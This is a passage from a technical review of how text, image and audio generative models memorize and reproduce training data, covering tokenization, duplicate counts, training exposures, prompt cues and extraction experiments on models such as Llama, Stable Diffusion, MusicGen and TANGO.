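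By this calculation, a model that gave every token the same probability would reproduce the text passage more than 500 times as often as the image. But this assumes that q is the same for text, music and images, and we have no reason to expect that, because the amount of content in a token depends on the tokenizer. Splitting the same content into more tokens doesn't by itself make it harder to reproduce. If another tokenizer split the 50-token passage into 100 tokens, and the model still gave the whole passage a probability of 0.61, the average probability per token would rise from 0.99 to about 0.995.

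Tokens in different media also hold different amounts of information. A Llama 1 token is one of 32,000 possible tokens, so it can carry up to 15 bits, while a token from MusicGen's first codebook can carry up to 11 and a MusicLM semantic token up to 10. Most tokens carry much less than the maximum because the context makes them predictable. The chance of an exact match also depends on which tokens the tester compares. MusicGen's four codebooks use 1,000 tokens for five seconds of music, and if each token has a 0.99 chance of matching, the chance that all of them match is 0.00004.

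### Memorized sequences

A model assigns much higher probability to the tokens in a passage it has memorized than to those in ordinary text. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 30B had a 35 percent chance of reproducing a 50-token quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, or an average probability of 0.979 per token.

Repeating text in training can greatly raise these probabilities. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on educational web pages mixed with excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long, the length of the model's context window, and the researchers controlled how often it appeared. In their model with eight billion weights, the average probability per token was about 0.06 for excerpts that appeared once and 0.988 for those that appeared 128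 times.

Greedy decoding can reproduce long sequences that sampling would rarely reproduce, because it picks the most probable token at every step. It copies the target exactly if the right token is always the most probable one, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99. Sampling multiplies the probabilities, so it would reproduce 500 tokens in a row only about 0.2 percent of the time if every token had a probability of exactly 0.988. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding and gave this model the first 50 tokens of 500 excerpts that it had seen 128 times each. For 248 of the excerpts, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without error. That is more tokens than MusicGen needs for a 30-second clip. Cooper and colleagues also used a deterministic method to obtain a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the first few words of the book.

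Length still matters under greedy decoding, because every step is another chance for a wrong token to rank first. But the values in the table don't predict the results of greedy tests, including those of MusicLM and MusicGen.

Probabilities also vary along a sequence, so an exact match can be unlikely even when the average probability is high. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.05, the average is 0.98, but the chance of an exact match is below 5 percent. A training method called Goldfish loss uses this effect to limit exact copying by skipping some of the tokens in a passage when it adjusts the weights. It skips the same tokens each time the passage comes up, so the model never learns them from that passage and has to guess them when it generates the text. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open language models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, that were trained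 this way and saw some Gutenberg texts up to 128 times. Even with a 5,000-token prefix, their 500-token continuations overlapped with the originals no more than unrelated books do. An average over such long continuations could hide an occasional short copy, but Xu and colleagues' models, which were trained without Goldfish loss, reproduced long stretches in a very similar test.

Exact matching also leaves out the probability a model assigns to close variants of the target. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B failed to complete exactly, Cooper and colleagues found that the exact text had a probability of 14.3 percent, and two slightly different versions had 14.8 and 6.7 percent. The chance of getting a recognizable copy was therefore at least 35.8 percent, two and a half times the chance of an exact copy. When the researchers counted near-verbatim copies of Wikipedia passages,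 the share they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

The correction would probably be larger for music, because many different codec sequences sound alike, while any variant of a sentence changes at least one word or punctuation mark. A music model could be very likely to copy a recording but give its exact token sequence almost no probability, because the probability is spread over thousands of sequences that sound alike.

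### The MusicLM and MusicGen experiments

To measure memorization in MusicLM, Agostinelli and colleagues prompted the model's first stage with randomly chosen training examples. Each prompt contained twelve tokens summarizing the character of the recording, followed by zero to ten seconds of the recording's semantic tokens. The model then generated the next five seconds, or 125 tokens. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the continuations matched the original exactly, even after a ten-second prompt.

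Different tokens can sound alike, so the researchers also looked for approximate matches by comparing token counts, with a smaller penalty for replacing a token with a similar one. To set the cutoff, they paired continuations with the wrong originals and chose a value that fewer than 0.01 percent of these pairs passed. They found approximate matches for about 1 percent of the examples. The share rose with prompt length, although some continuations matched without any semantic tokens in the prompt.

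The closest matches came from the least varied music. A typical 125-token sequence had an entropy of 4.6 bits, equivalent to using about 24 tokens equally often. The closest matches averaged 1.0 bit, equivalent to using two tokens equally often. Because the test ignores token order, two sequences with so little variety can easily match. The closest matches are therefore among the weakest evidence of memorization.

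The cutoff also doesn't account for repetition within a recording. Pairing each continuation with an unrelated recording shows how often two random pieces of music match by chance, but a model given ten seconds of a steady drum pattern will often match the original just by continuing the pattern, even if the recording wasn't in its training data. This could also explain why longer prompts led to more matches. A comparison with similar recordings the model wasn't trained on would have separated memorization from continuing a pattern. The exact-match result, by contrast, could undercount memorization, because it would miss a continuation that differed from the original by a single inaudible change.

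Copet and colleagues adapted the test for MusicGen. They took 20,000 random training examples and gave the model each recording's description and an excerpt from the recording. The model continued the recording for five seconds by greedy decoding, and the researchers compared the 250 generated tokens from the first codebook with the originals. They counted exact matches and partial matches, which required at least 80 percent of the tokens (200) to match. They repeated this with excerpts of different lengths and with models of 300 million, 1.5 billion and 3.3 billion weights.

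The paper plots the two match rates without stating their values, so they can't be compared precisely with MusicLM's 0.2 percent. The partial-match rule allows 50 wrong tokens, but a continuation that starts a frame early or late could still fail even if every note is right. A low match rate therefore doesn't rule out copies that a listener would recognize.

### Longer prefixes and longer targets

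A longer target is never more likely to match exactly than its own opening, because each added token multiplies the probability of a match by at most 1. A longer cue, by contrast, usually makes a match more likely, because it gives the model more information about which passage to continue.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how prefix length affects exact reproduction in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens (about 127 characters) exactly for 33 percent of passages. With a 450-token prefix, the share rose to 65 percent. The researchers deliberately chose many passages that occur often in the training data, so neither figure describes ordinary training text. They also drew a separate set of passages for each length, so part of the increase could come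 from the kind of text that websites repeat for 500 tokens at a stretch, such as software licenses, rather than from the longer prefix.

Cooper and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same books with prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens, again with 50-token targets. Longer prefixes generally made more of a book extractable, but each increase helped less than the one before, and some passages could not be extracted at any length. They also tested a novel from 2025, which came out after all the models they studied. Apart from the copyright notice, Llama 3.1 70B gave none of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, even with 800 tokens of the real text as a prefix. A long prefix can help a model retrieve a passage it has memorized, but it can't make the model produce the distinctive text of a book it has never seen.

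Xu and colleagues found an exception to the rule that longer prefixes work better. When the prefix came from the beginning of a training excerpt, recall in their smaller models was best with short prefixes and fell as the prefix grew. The model with eight billion weights did well at every length. When the prefix started 64 or 128 tokens into the excerpt, longer prefixes helped, but recall never reached the level achieved with short prefixes from the beginning. The researchers then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt in the training data with text from other books. Models trained on this data reproduced almost nothing of the remaining text, even after training on it 128 times.

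These models seem to have relied on the opening of the context window to reproduce everything that followed. That may be partly because the experiment put every copy of an excerpt at the same place in the window, whereas copies in ordinary training data can appear at many positions. In the book experiments, Cooper and colleagues took prefixes from throughout each book and still found almost all of *1984* in Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that large commercial models depend less on the opening.

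A long prefix can reveal so much of an image that a model can reproduce the rest without having memorized it. Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered more training images from VAR and RAR, two autoregressive image models, when they supplied more of each image's tokens. Beyond 30 tokens, the models also began to reproduce images that weren't in the training data. For MAR, another image model, the limit was five tokens.

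For VAR, the reason is probably the order of the tokens. The first 30 are the first four grids (1 + 4 + 9 + 16), so they contain a rough version of the whole picture, though they are only 4 percent of its tokens. The opening of a chapter, by contrast, doesn't contain a rough version of the next paragraph. Prefixes of the same length, or even the same share of the target, are therefore not equally strong cues in different media.

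Testing a language model at many prefix and suffix lengths takes little compute. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) explains that running a model once over a passage gives the probability of every token in it. The tester can then split the passage into a prefix and suffix at any point and multiply the probabilities of the suffix tokens. But moving the split changes both the prefix and the suffix. Suppose the second to sixth tokens of a passage have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. With a one-token prefix, the chance of reproducing the other five tokens is 0.10. With a three-token prefix, the chance of reproducing the remaining three is 0.85. The increase comes entirely from dropping the two least likely tokens from the suffix. To measure the effect of the prefix alone, the tester has to keep the suffix fixed and run the model again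 with a shorter or longer prefix.

### Vocabulary size

The length calculation takes a trained model's probabilities as given. Tokenization could also affect how much the model memorizes during training, and some direct evidence from text supports this. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) trained small transformers on the same data with different vocabulary sizes. A larger vocabulary comes from more byte-pair merges, so the same text takes fewer tokens.

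In one experiment, models had to learn labels that the researchers had assigned at random to 367,388 pairs of sentences, so they could get the labels right only by memorizing them. One model learned about 87 percent of the labels with a vocabulary of 611 tokens and more than 98 percent with 18,336. In another experiment, the researchers trained language models on 14 million questions and answers and then asked the questions again. Models with larger vocabularies reproduced the training answer more often and were more vulnerable to membership inference, which tests whether an example was in the training data. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of weights about the same, although the weights that a larger vocabulary adds could explain some of it.

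Merging tokens also removes redundancy from the text and increases the number of different tokens. To test the role of redundancy, Kharitonov and colleagues trained models to memorize random labels for every possible string of zeros and ones of a given length, a dataset with no redundancy to remove. Models still memorized the labels better when the vocabulary was larger. They then enlarged the vocabulary without shortening the text by randomly replacing each token with one of two synonyms, so that "cat" became "cat1" or "cat2". This made memorization worse at first and helped only once the vocabulary was quite large. By elimination, they concluded that merging tokens improves memorization mainly because it shortens sequences, which probably makes it easier for a transformer to link the relevant tokens.

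This evidence is limited because the researchers never varied length by itself, and they trained their models on the same data for dozens or hundreds of passes, far more than a large language model normally gets. The models also had to recall a label or a short answer, not a long passage. Still, the result points to a possible effect of length that the multiplication argument doesn't explain. A model may learn a short sequence more thoroughly than a long one with the same content, regardless of how the tester later samples from it.

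If this also holds for music, newer codecs could make copying more common. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe one such codec, from the 2026 system Qwen-Music, that uses a single codebook and 25 tokens per second. Thirty seconds of music takes 750 tokens, compared with 6,000 in MusicGen. The codec's designers trained it to preserve lyrics and pitch and left most other details of the sound to a separate model, so a language model that memorized these tokens would have memorized the lyrics and melody.

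Researchers usually explain differences in verbatim memorization between media by tokenization, repetition in the training data, the cue or the sampling method. Tokenization is the least directly tested of the four. The controlled evidence comes from small text models, and the music experiments each used one codec, so they can't show how a different codec would change the results. A direct test would train the same music model on the same recordings with two different codecs, give both versions the same cues, and have listeners compare the outputs with the training music. Counts of matching tokens wouldn't be comparable, because the two codecs produce different tokens.

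## Duplicates, dataset size and repeated training

Repetition has the strongest experimental support of the usual explanations for differences between media. Researchers have planted known numbers of copies of an item in the training data of text and image models and measured what the models retained. There is less evidence for audio. The results are difficult to compare because how often a model trains on an item depends on several things besides the number of copies.

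### Why copies reinforce one another

Each training step adjusts a language model's weights to make the correct tokens in a batch of examples a little more probable. A second copy of a passage adds another adjustment in the same direction. Training on unrelated examples changes the same weights, which partly undoes these adjustments. When Bordt and Pawelczyk trained their version of OLMo 2, the probability of a batch of text jumped right after the model trained on it, and much of the gain then disappeared as training continued.

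Later copies also tend to add less than earlier ones. Next-token training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore 90 times stronger for a token with a probability of 0.1 than for one at 0.99.

If later examples overwrite a model's memory of a passage, the passage's last appearance should matter more than its first. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models of one billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. When all the copies of the test passages came in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized them. When the copies came in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they were spread over the whole run. *Apertus* reports a possible opposite effect, with texts from the first nine trillion tokens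 memorized better than those from the last three trillion. But Goldfish loss kept memorization in those models so low that the difference is hard to interpret.

For diffusion models, the effect of copies follows from the training objective. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, describe the ideal denoiser, which minimizes the training error exactly. Given a noisy image y, its best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of the training images:

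guess(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to mᵢ × exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here mᵢ is the number of copies of image xᵢ, and σ is the noise level. Suppose y is equally far from two training images, one that appears once and one that appears nine times, and all the others are much farther away. The guess is then 10 percent the first image and 90 percent the second, so each denoising step pulls the picture toward the duplicated one.

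Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a model that reached this ideal could generate only training images. Real diffusion models produce new pictures because they fall short of it. How close they come depends on dataset size, network size and length of training.

### Copies and model size in language models

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured the effects of duplication and model size in the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to six billion weights. They grouped passages by how often they occurred in the training data, from twice to about 900 times, and counted how many a model completed exactly. The relation was roughly log-linear:

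share completed = a + b × log(number of copies)

Each doubling of the number of copies therefore added about the same number of percentage points. Likewise, each tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

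These passages already existed in the data, so the frequent ones may also have been easier to predict. For example, T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space. The rule for model size also doesn't always hold across families. An OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller share of the test passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data, which also overlapped only partly with GPT-Neo's.

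Wei and colleagues solved the first problem by choosing at random how often each passage would appear. They inserted book excerpts, biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into the training data of models with one or eight billion weights. The insertions made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller training set. The table shows how well the probabilities from the eight-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens separated inserted book passages from similar ones the researchers had left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

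| Copies of each passage | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

Exact reproduction takes more copies than detection by a membership test. For Wikipedia passages in the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the average probability was measurably higher with four copies, but exact reproduction began to rise only at 16. The larger model memorized more than the smaller one at the same number of copies. A book's popularity made almost no difference, which suggests that copies of the passage itself matter much more than other text about the book.

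The form of the copies matters too. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two three-billion-parameter language models on the same data, which included book excerpts that appeared 1 to 128 times. They trained one model on the excerpts in their normal left-to-right order. For the other, they split each copy into a beginning, a middle and an end at new random points, and moved the middle to the end so that the model would learn to fill gaps. They then gave both models 100-token prefixes and counted the cases in which a model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the next 32 tokens.

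The left-to-right model passed this test for 3,279 of about 337,000 targets, and the gap-filling model for 2,230. As copies were added, the first model's rate rose quickly and then leveled off, in line with the log-linear rule. The second model's rate rose in a nearly straight line and was higher than the first model's at 128 copies. The researchers' explanation is that identical copies reinforce one continuation, while differently cut copies spread the learning over many partial ones. Random crops of photographs and random excerpts of songs may have a similar effect, since they also give the model a slightly different item each time, but the experiment covered only text.

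### Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues concentrated on duplicated images because they expected them to be far easier to extract. Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights and trained on 160 million images. They prompted it with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images.

Generating 500 pictures per caption recovered 109 training images, about one for every 3,200 captions. Most of these images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although 100 copies are only about one in a million training examples. More than half were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters.

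The search targeted duplicates, so it provides little evidence of how often Stable Diffusion copies images that appear only once. To look for such cases, the researchers tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images, those whose CLIP embeddings were farthest on average from their 1,000 nearest neighbors, but extracted none.

The same method worked better on Imagen, a Google model with two billion weights. Of the images the researchers tested, Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated and 3 of the 500 most unusual. Those three each appeared only once in the training data, so a diffusion model can copy an image that has no duplicates there.

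Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion, but their results for duplicated images don't establish this. They tested Imagen on its 1,000 most duplicated images and Stable Diffusion on its 350,000 most duplicated, many of which had far fewer copies. If all 109 images that Stable Diffusion reproduced had been among its own top 1,000, its rate there would have been about 11 percent, well above Imagen's 2.3 percent. The results for outlier images are better evidence, since Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 and Stable Diffusion none of 10,000. But Imagen was also larger, trained for more steps and had a smaller dataset, and any of these could account for the difference.

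### CIFAR-10 and planted images

The same researchers recovered 1,280 different CIFAR-10 training images from about a million outputs. The outputs came from 16 models, each trained on half of the 50,000 pictures, so the total overstates what a single model would reproduce. Two published diffusion models, trained on the whole collection, produced 232 and 301 copies per million images. Five GANs, an older kind of image generator in which one network is trained to make images that a second network classifies as real, produced between 49 and 150. Since all these models made the same kind of picture from the same data, the medium can't explain the difference in how much they copied.

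Gu and colleagues found no copies in 10,000 images from a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible, because at the rate of the published models, 10,000 images would contain only a handful of copies. Gu and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which counts an output as a copy only if the nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule misses almost every copy of a duplicated image, because the duplicate is just as close to the output.

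To measure the effect of duplicates, López Amado and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after repeating 64 of its images between 2 and 800 times, with eight images for each number of repetitions. Of 50,000 generated pictures, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of a repeated image. A model that matched the training data perfectly would also have generated these images often, but only about a fifth of the time, because that was their share of the enlarged training set.

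The training data in a second experiment consisted of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus others, such as handwritten digits, each added between 1 and 32 times. Among 100,000 generated images, copies of an added image appeared only if it was in the training data about eight or more times. Picking a training image at random 100,000 times would have produced an image added only once about nine times.

Some of the added images left traces in the model without ever appearing in the output. To detect them, the researchers gave the model a clean training image and repeatedly fed its output back in at a fixed noise setting. A memorized image remains stable even when the noise setting is high. They set the cutoff so that 5 percent of images from outside the training data would be flagged. The test flagged 88 percent of the colored digits that had never appeared in the output, but only 26 percent of the ordinary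 CIFAR-10 pictures.

The theory for the ideal denoiser predicts this difference. For a rare image that makes up a share θ of the data and lies at a distance d from its only neighbor, the highest noise level at which it keeps its hold is about

d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles this level, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only about 4 percent if the image makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. An unusual picture can therefore be memorized from a single copy, but the model will rarely generate it because the picture makes up so little of the training data.

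In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested smaller numbers of copies. They gave each training image a gray border of a random shade and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 5,000 images. They then showed the model an image and had it fill in the border. Each copy of a duplicated image had its own shade, and the image counted as memorized if the model's border came close to any of those shades. At the loosest tolerance, the share of duplicated images memorized rose from 50 percent with two copies to 68 percent with five.

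Guessing could explain that whole increase. At this tolerance, a random guess has about a 20 percent chance of matching a given shade, so it would match at least one of two shades 36 percent of the time and at least one of five 67 percent of the time. The evidence is much better at the strictest tolerance, where the share rose from 10 to 36 percent, while guessing would raise it from about 2 to 5 percent.

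### TANGO and Stable Audio

In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) studied TANGO, a diffusion model that generates ten-second sound clips from text. They trained one version on 1,000 clips and another on 5,000, and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 45,000. They generated one clip from every training caption and searched for matches with two measures, one based on spectrograms and one on CLAP embeddings. They then checked the closest matches by hand and did not count steady tones or plain noise as copies.

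| Training clips | Copies found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 90 percent of outputs |
| 5,000 | 31 by spectrogram and 28 by CLAP, out of 178 candidates each |
| about 45,000 | roughly 5 to 10 per 10,000 clips |

One measure detected 31 copies from the 5,000-clip model and the other detected 28, but only two copies were detected by both. Biologists estimate an animal population from two partial counts by multiplying the counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 31 × 28 / 2 = 434 copies, or nearly 9 percent of the outputs, although the researchers confirmed only 57. The estimate is very rough because the overlap is only two, and it is too high if the measures respond to different kinds of sound. Still, it suggests that the search missed many copies.

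Bralios and colleagues also found 88 groups of duplicates in the full training set, with 257 clips in all, and no generated copies of any of them. This doesn't show that duplication is harmless in audio. The groups had about three clips each, while the images extracted from Stable Diffusion typically had 100 copies in its training data. At the overall rate of 5 to 10 per 10,000, 257 clips would yield less than one generated copy on average, and only one to three even if duplication made copying ten times as likely.

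The developers of Stable Audio reported similar results for much larger datasets. *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) describes training Stable Audio 2 on 806,284 files, mostly music. The researchers found 5,566 repeated recordings in the dataset and heard no copies in the model's output. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,549 repeated recordings in a dataset of 486,492. The researchers generated audio from the descriptions of those repeated recordings and from 11,000 random training prompts, ranked the outputs by their CLAP similarity to the training data, and listened to the 50 closest. The most similar were simple sounds, such as a storm or a pure tone, and the researchers judged none of them to be copies.

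A test of this size would probably have found little in Stable Diffusion either. In the image study, 109 of the 350,000 captions produced copies, so a random sample of 11,000 would include three or four of those captions. Some of them might not have produced a copy if the study had generated one picture per caption instead of 500, and captions drawn from the whole training set would have produced even fewer copies. The Stable Audio researchers also used CLAP to choose what to listen to, and the MixAudio audit showed that CLAP can miss a lot.

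The published counts therefore don't show whether audio models memorize more or less than image models. TANGO's rate of 5 to 10 copies per 10,000 captions is higher than Stable Diffusion's 3 per 10,000, even though most of TANGO's clips had no duplicates. But TANGO's dataset was thousands of times smaller, and Bralios and colleagues accepted looser matches.

### Finding and removing duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find in text because a program can sort every position in a collection by the words that follow it, which puts identical passages next to each other. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that exact repeats made up about 7 percent of C4, a large collection of web pages, and 19 percent of a collection of news articles.

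Near-duplicates are harder to detect than exact duplicates and strengthen memorization almost as much. *Merlin* cites an estimate that a slightly altered copy of a text adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Even short shared phrases can contribute. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes 177 cases in which a language model began to reproduce an email address only after further training. The training data held no exact duplicates of the addresses, but the newly added text contained overlapping names. When the researchers removed that text and repeated the training step, the model reproduced only 10 of the 177 addresses.

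Two images or recordings can look or sound identical but be completely different files. Websites crop, resize and compress photographs. A song may exist as an original release, a remaster, a radio edit and several compressed files, each with a different volume or a few extra milliseconds of silence at the start. Comparing files byte by byte finds none of these copies, so developers compare embeddings and choose a similarity cutoff. A strict cutoff misses altered copies, and a loose one removes different items that look or sound alike. Bralios and colleagues found 276 groups of similar clips, but only 88 proved to be duplicates when they checked. Some came from different YouTube videos with the same opening sound.

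The Stable Audio researchers set their cutoff to find exact replicas, which made up less than 1 percent of each dataset. That is far below the figures for text, but the search could easily have missed a remaster or a new edit. Licensed music can also contain duplicates, as the double registrations in the MixAudio audit showed.

Removing duplicates has reduced memorization most clearly in text. *Merlin* reports that it reduced memorization about tenfold in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Carlini and colleagues later tested the same models on passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. The model trained on the full data completed 3.6 percent of these passages, and the model trained on data with exact duplicates removed completed 1.2 percent. Deduplication didn't help for passages that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because many slightly different versions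 remained.

For images, Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again. The number of training images they could extract fell 23 percent, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect on web-scale datasets like Stable Diffusion's, where copying was more closely tied to duplication. This is plausible because a model that goes over a small dataset many times sees even its unique images often. None of the audio studies retrained a model on deduplicated data, so they don't show how much deduplication would help for audio models.

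### Copies, passes, dataset size and model size

The number of times a model trains on an item depends on both the copies in the dataset and the number of passes over it, usually called epochs:

exposures = copies × passes

passes = training steps × examples per step / dataset size

If two models train for the same number of steps, the one with the smaller dataset repeats each item more often. This complicates the TANGO results, because Bralios and colleagues trained both of their small models for 62,200 steps, the maximum for the published model. With equal batch sizes, each of the 1,000 clips would have had about 45 times as many exposures as a clip in the full dataset. The fall from 90 percent to less than 0.1 percent could therefore come from the larger dataset, fewer exposures per clip, or both. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026)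 describes an image experiment with the same problem. After 50,000 steps of further training on 100 CIFAR-10 images, every sample was a copy, while training on 20,000 images produced no copies. But each of the 100 images was also used 200 times as often as each of the 20,000.

| Comparison | What differed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| TANGO, 1,000 clips or 45,000 | dataset size and exposures | far fewer copies with 45,000 |
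| Hubble, 100 or 500 billion tokens | dataset size | weaker memorization with 500 billion |
| Gu and colleagues, 2,000 to 50,000 images | dataset size | copies clearly present only at 5,000 or fewer |
| Stable Diffusion or Imagen | dataset size, exposures and model size | more outliers copied by Imagen |

In the Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues separated the effect of dataset size from that of repetition by inserting the same passages the same number of times into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Each model went through its data once. Memorization was weaker on nearly every test with the larger dataset, where more unrelated text came between the copies.

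Gu and colleagues did the same for images by training every model for 4,000 passes over its dataset. The models made almost no copies with 10,000 or more training images but a noticeable number with 5,000 or 2,000. Every image was seen equally often, so repetition can't explain the difference. The smaller datasets were most likely easier to memorize because the network had fewer images to store.

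More passes through the training data also increase copying. When Gu and colleagues extended training to 40,000 passes, more than 90 percent of the outputs from a model trained on 1,000 images were copies, though a model trained on 5,000 images still failed to reproduce most of them. Similarly, in Nasr and colleagues' membership test on CIFAR-10, the share of training images identified rose from 7 percent to nearly 100 percent as training continued and the generated pictures improved. In the language models of Xu and colleagues, changing the number of examples per step altered the amount of text recalled from heavily repeated excerpts by up to about 90 tokens out of 500.

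Larger networks can usually memorize more, but width and depth can have different effects. Gu and colleagues measured the largest training set at which at least 90 percent of an image model's outputs were copies of training images. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised this size from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Making it deeper increased copying at first and then reduced it. By contrast, *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports that among small language models, deeper networks generally memorized more.

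The amount of detail in each item also affects how many items a model can memorize. When Gu and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, the same network could memorize about 8,000 of them instead of 1,000. This makes it hard to compare a paragraph with a photograph or a song, even when the training data contains the same number of copies of each.

The number of exposures also differs greatly between media. Large language models usually train on a passage with one copy in the dataset only once or a few times. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, a CIFAR-10 image with one copy was used 4,000 times, and the model trained on the full dataset still produced no detectable copies. Xu and colleagues' largest language model could reproduce thousands of tokens from about half of the book excerpts it had trained on 128 times. Text may be easier to memorize, but the language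 model was also far larger and was prompted with 50 tokens of the original, while the image model was given no cue from the image.

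## Which prompts bring back a training example

A text test usually gives the model the first part of a document and checks whether it produces the next part. Most image tests give the model only a caption, which contains none of the picture. Some of the gap in memorization between text and image models could therefore come from the prompts. Image models that can continue a picture from its opening tokens help to check this, as do language models that can fill in text from either side.

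### What a prefix gives away

A language model learns to predict each token of a document from the tokens before it. When a tester enters the first 50 tokens of a training document, the model receives the same input from which it learned to predict token 51. If it predicts that token correctly, the input for the next token also matches the training data, and so on through the passage.

During training, an image diffusion model receives a caption and a noisy version of the image, which at most noise levels still shows part of the picture. A test that prompts the model with only the caption starts generation from pure noise, which doesn't favor the training image over any other.

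A caption can still single out one image. Choosing among the 160 million images in Stable Diffusion's training set takes about 27 bits of information, and a dozen specific words can easily supply that. For the ideal denoiser, adding a caption c to the noisy image y restricts the average to the training images that had that caption:

guess(y, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, summed only over images i with caption c

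If 10,000 images share the caption "a cat", the random starting noise determines which way the picture develops. If only one image has the caption, the sum has a single term, so the guess is that image regardless of the noise. Real models generalize across similar captions, so even a unique caption usually produces a new picture. But if a caption appeared hundreds of times with the same image, a model can come close to reproducing that image from any starting noise.

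A caption therefore works only if the model associates it with one image. A prefix identifies the document and also supplies the subject, the style and the exact words before the target. The table compares the cues used in several tests. The last row describes the prompts in a German court case about Suno, a commercial song generator.

| Model | What the tester enters | What the model has to produce |
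|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, Llama | 50 or more tokens of a document | the next 50 tokens |
| Stable Diffusion | a caption | the whole picture |
| VAR | a class label and 30 of a picture's 680 tokens | the other 650 tokens |
| LLaDA | 50 of a passage's 100 tokens, in any position | the other 50 tokens |
| MusicGen | a description and an excerpt of a recording | the next five seconds |
| Suno | lyrics, style and title | the music |

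A text test as hard as a caption test would give the model a summary of a page and check whether it reproduced the exact wording. For an image test to be as easy as a prefix test, the model would have to see part of the picture. Wang and Asokan point out that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the 2023 image study, describes such a test. The researchers had diffusion models fill in masked regions of images, and the models reconstructed training images more faithfully than images outside the training data.

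### Image models that continue a picture

Kowalczuk and colleagues gave image models a cue much closer to a text prefix. They tested VAR, RAR and MAR, three families of autoregressive models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.27 million photographs in 1,000 classes. These models normally generate a picture from a class label such as "wine bottle", which is an even looser cue than a caption.

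To find images that a model might have memorized, the researchers ran every training image through it and measured how well it predicted the image's tokens when given the correct earlier tokens. This takes one pass per image, which is much less computation than generating the image. They kept the five best-predicted images in each class, or 5,000 per model. They then gave the model the class label and the first few tokens of each candidate (30 for VAR and RAR, 5 for MAR) and had it complete the image. VAR and RAR always took the most probable token. The researchers counted a completed image as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75.

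VAR-d30, the largest VAR model, reproduced 698 of its 5,000 candidates, or 14 percent. RAR-XXL reproduced 36 and MAR-H reproduced 5. The smaller models in each family reproduced none. All the copies differed from the originals in at least some tokens, so the exact-match test that researchers use for text would have found none of them.

Many of the copied photographs had unusual backgrounds, and some were badly cropped or stretched. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that such details in the prefix point the model to one training image. VAR-d30 also reproduced one picture from its class label, without any image tokens.

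To check whether the prefixes alone revealed enough to complete an image, the researchers ran the test on ImageNet's validation images, which the models hadn't trained on, and found no copies. This control may be weaker than it looks, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, compared with about 1,270 training images. The five most predictable images out of 1,270 will tend to be easier to complete than any of the 50, even for a model that has memorized nothing.

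### Comparing these results with diffusion models

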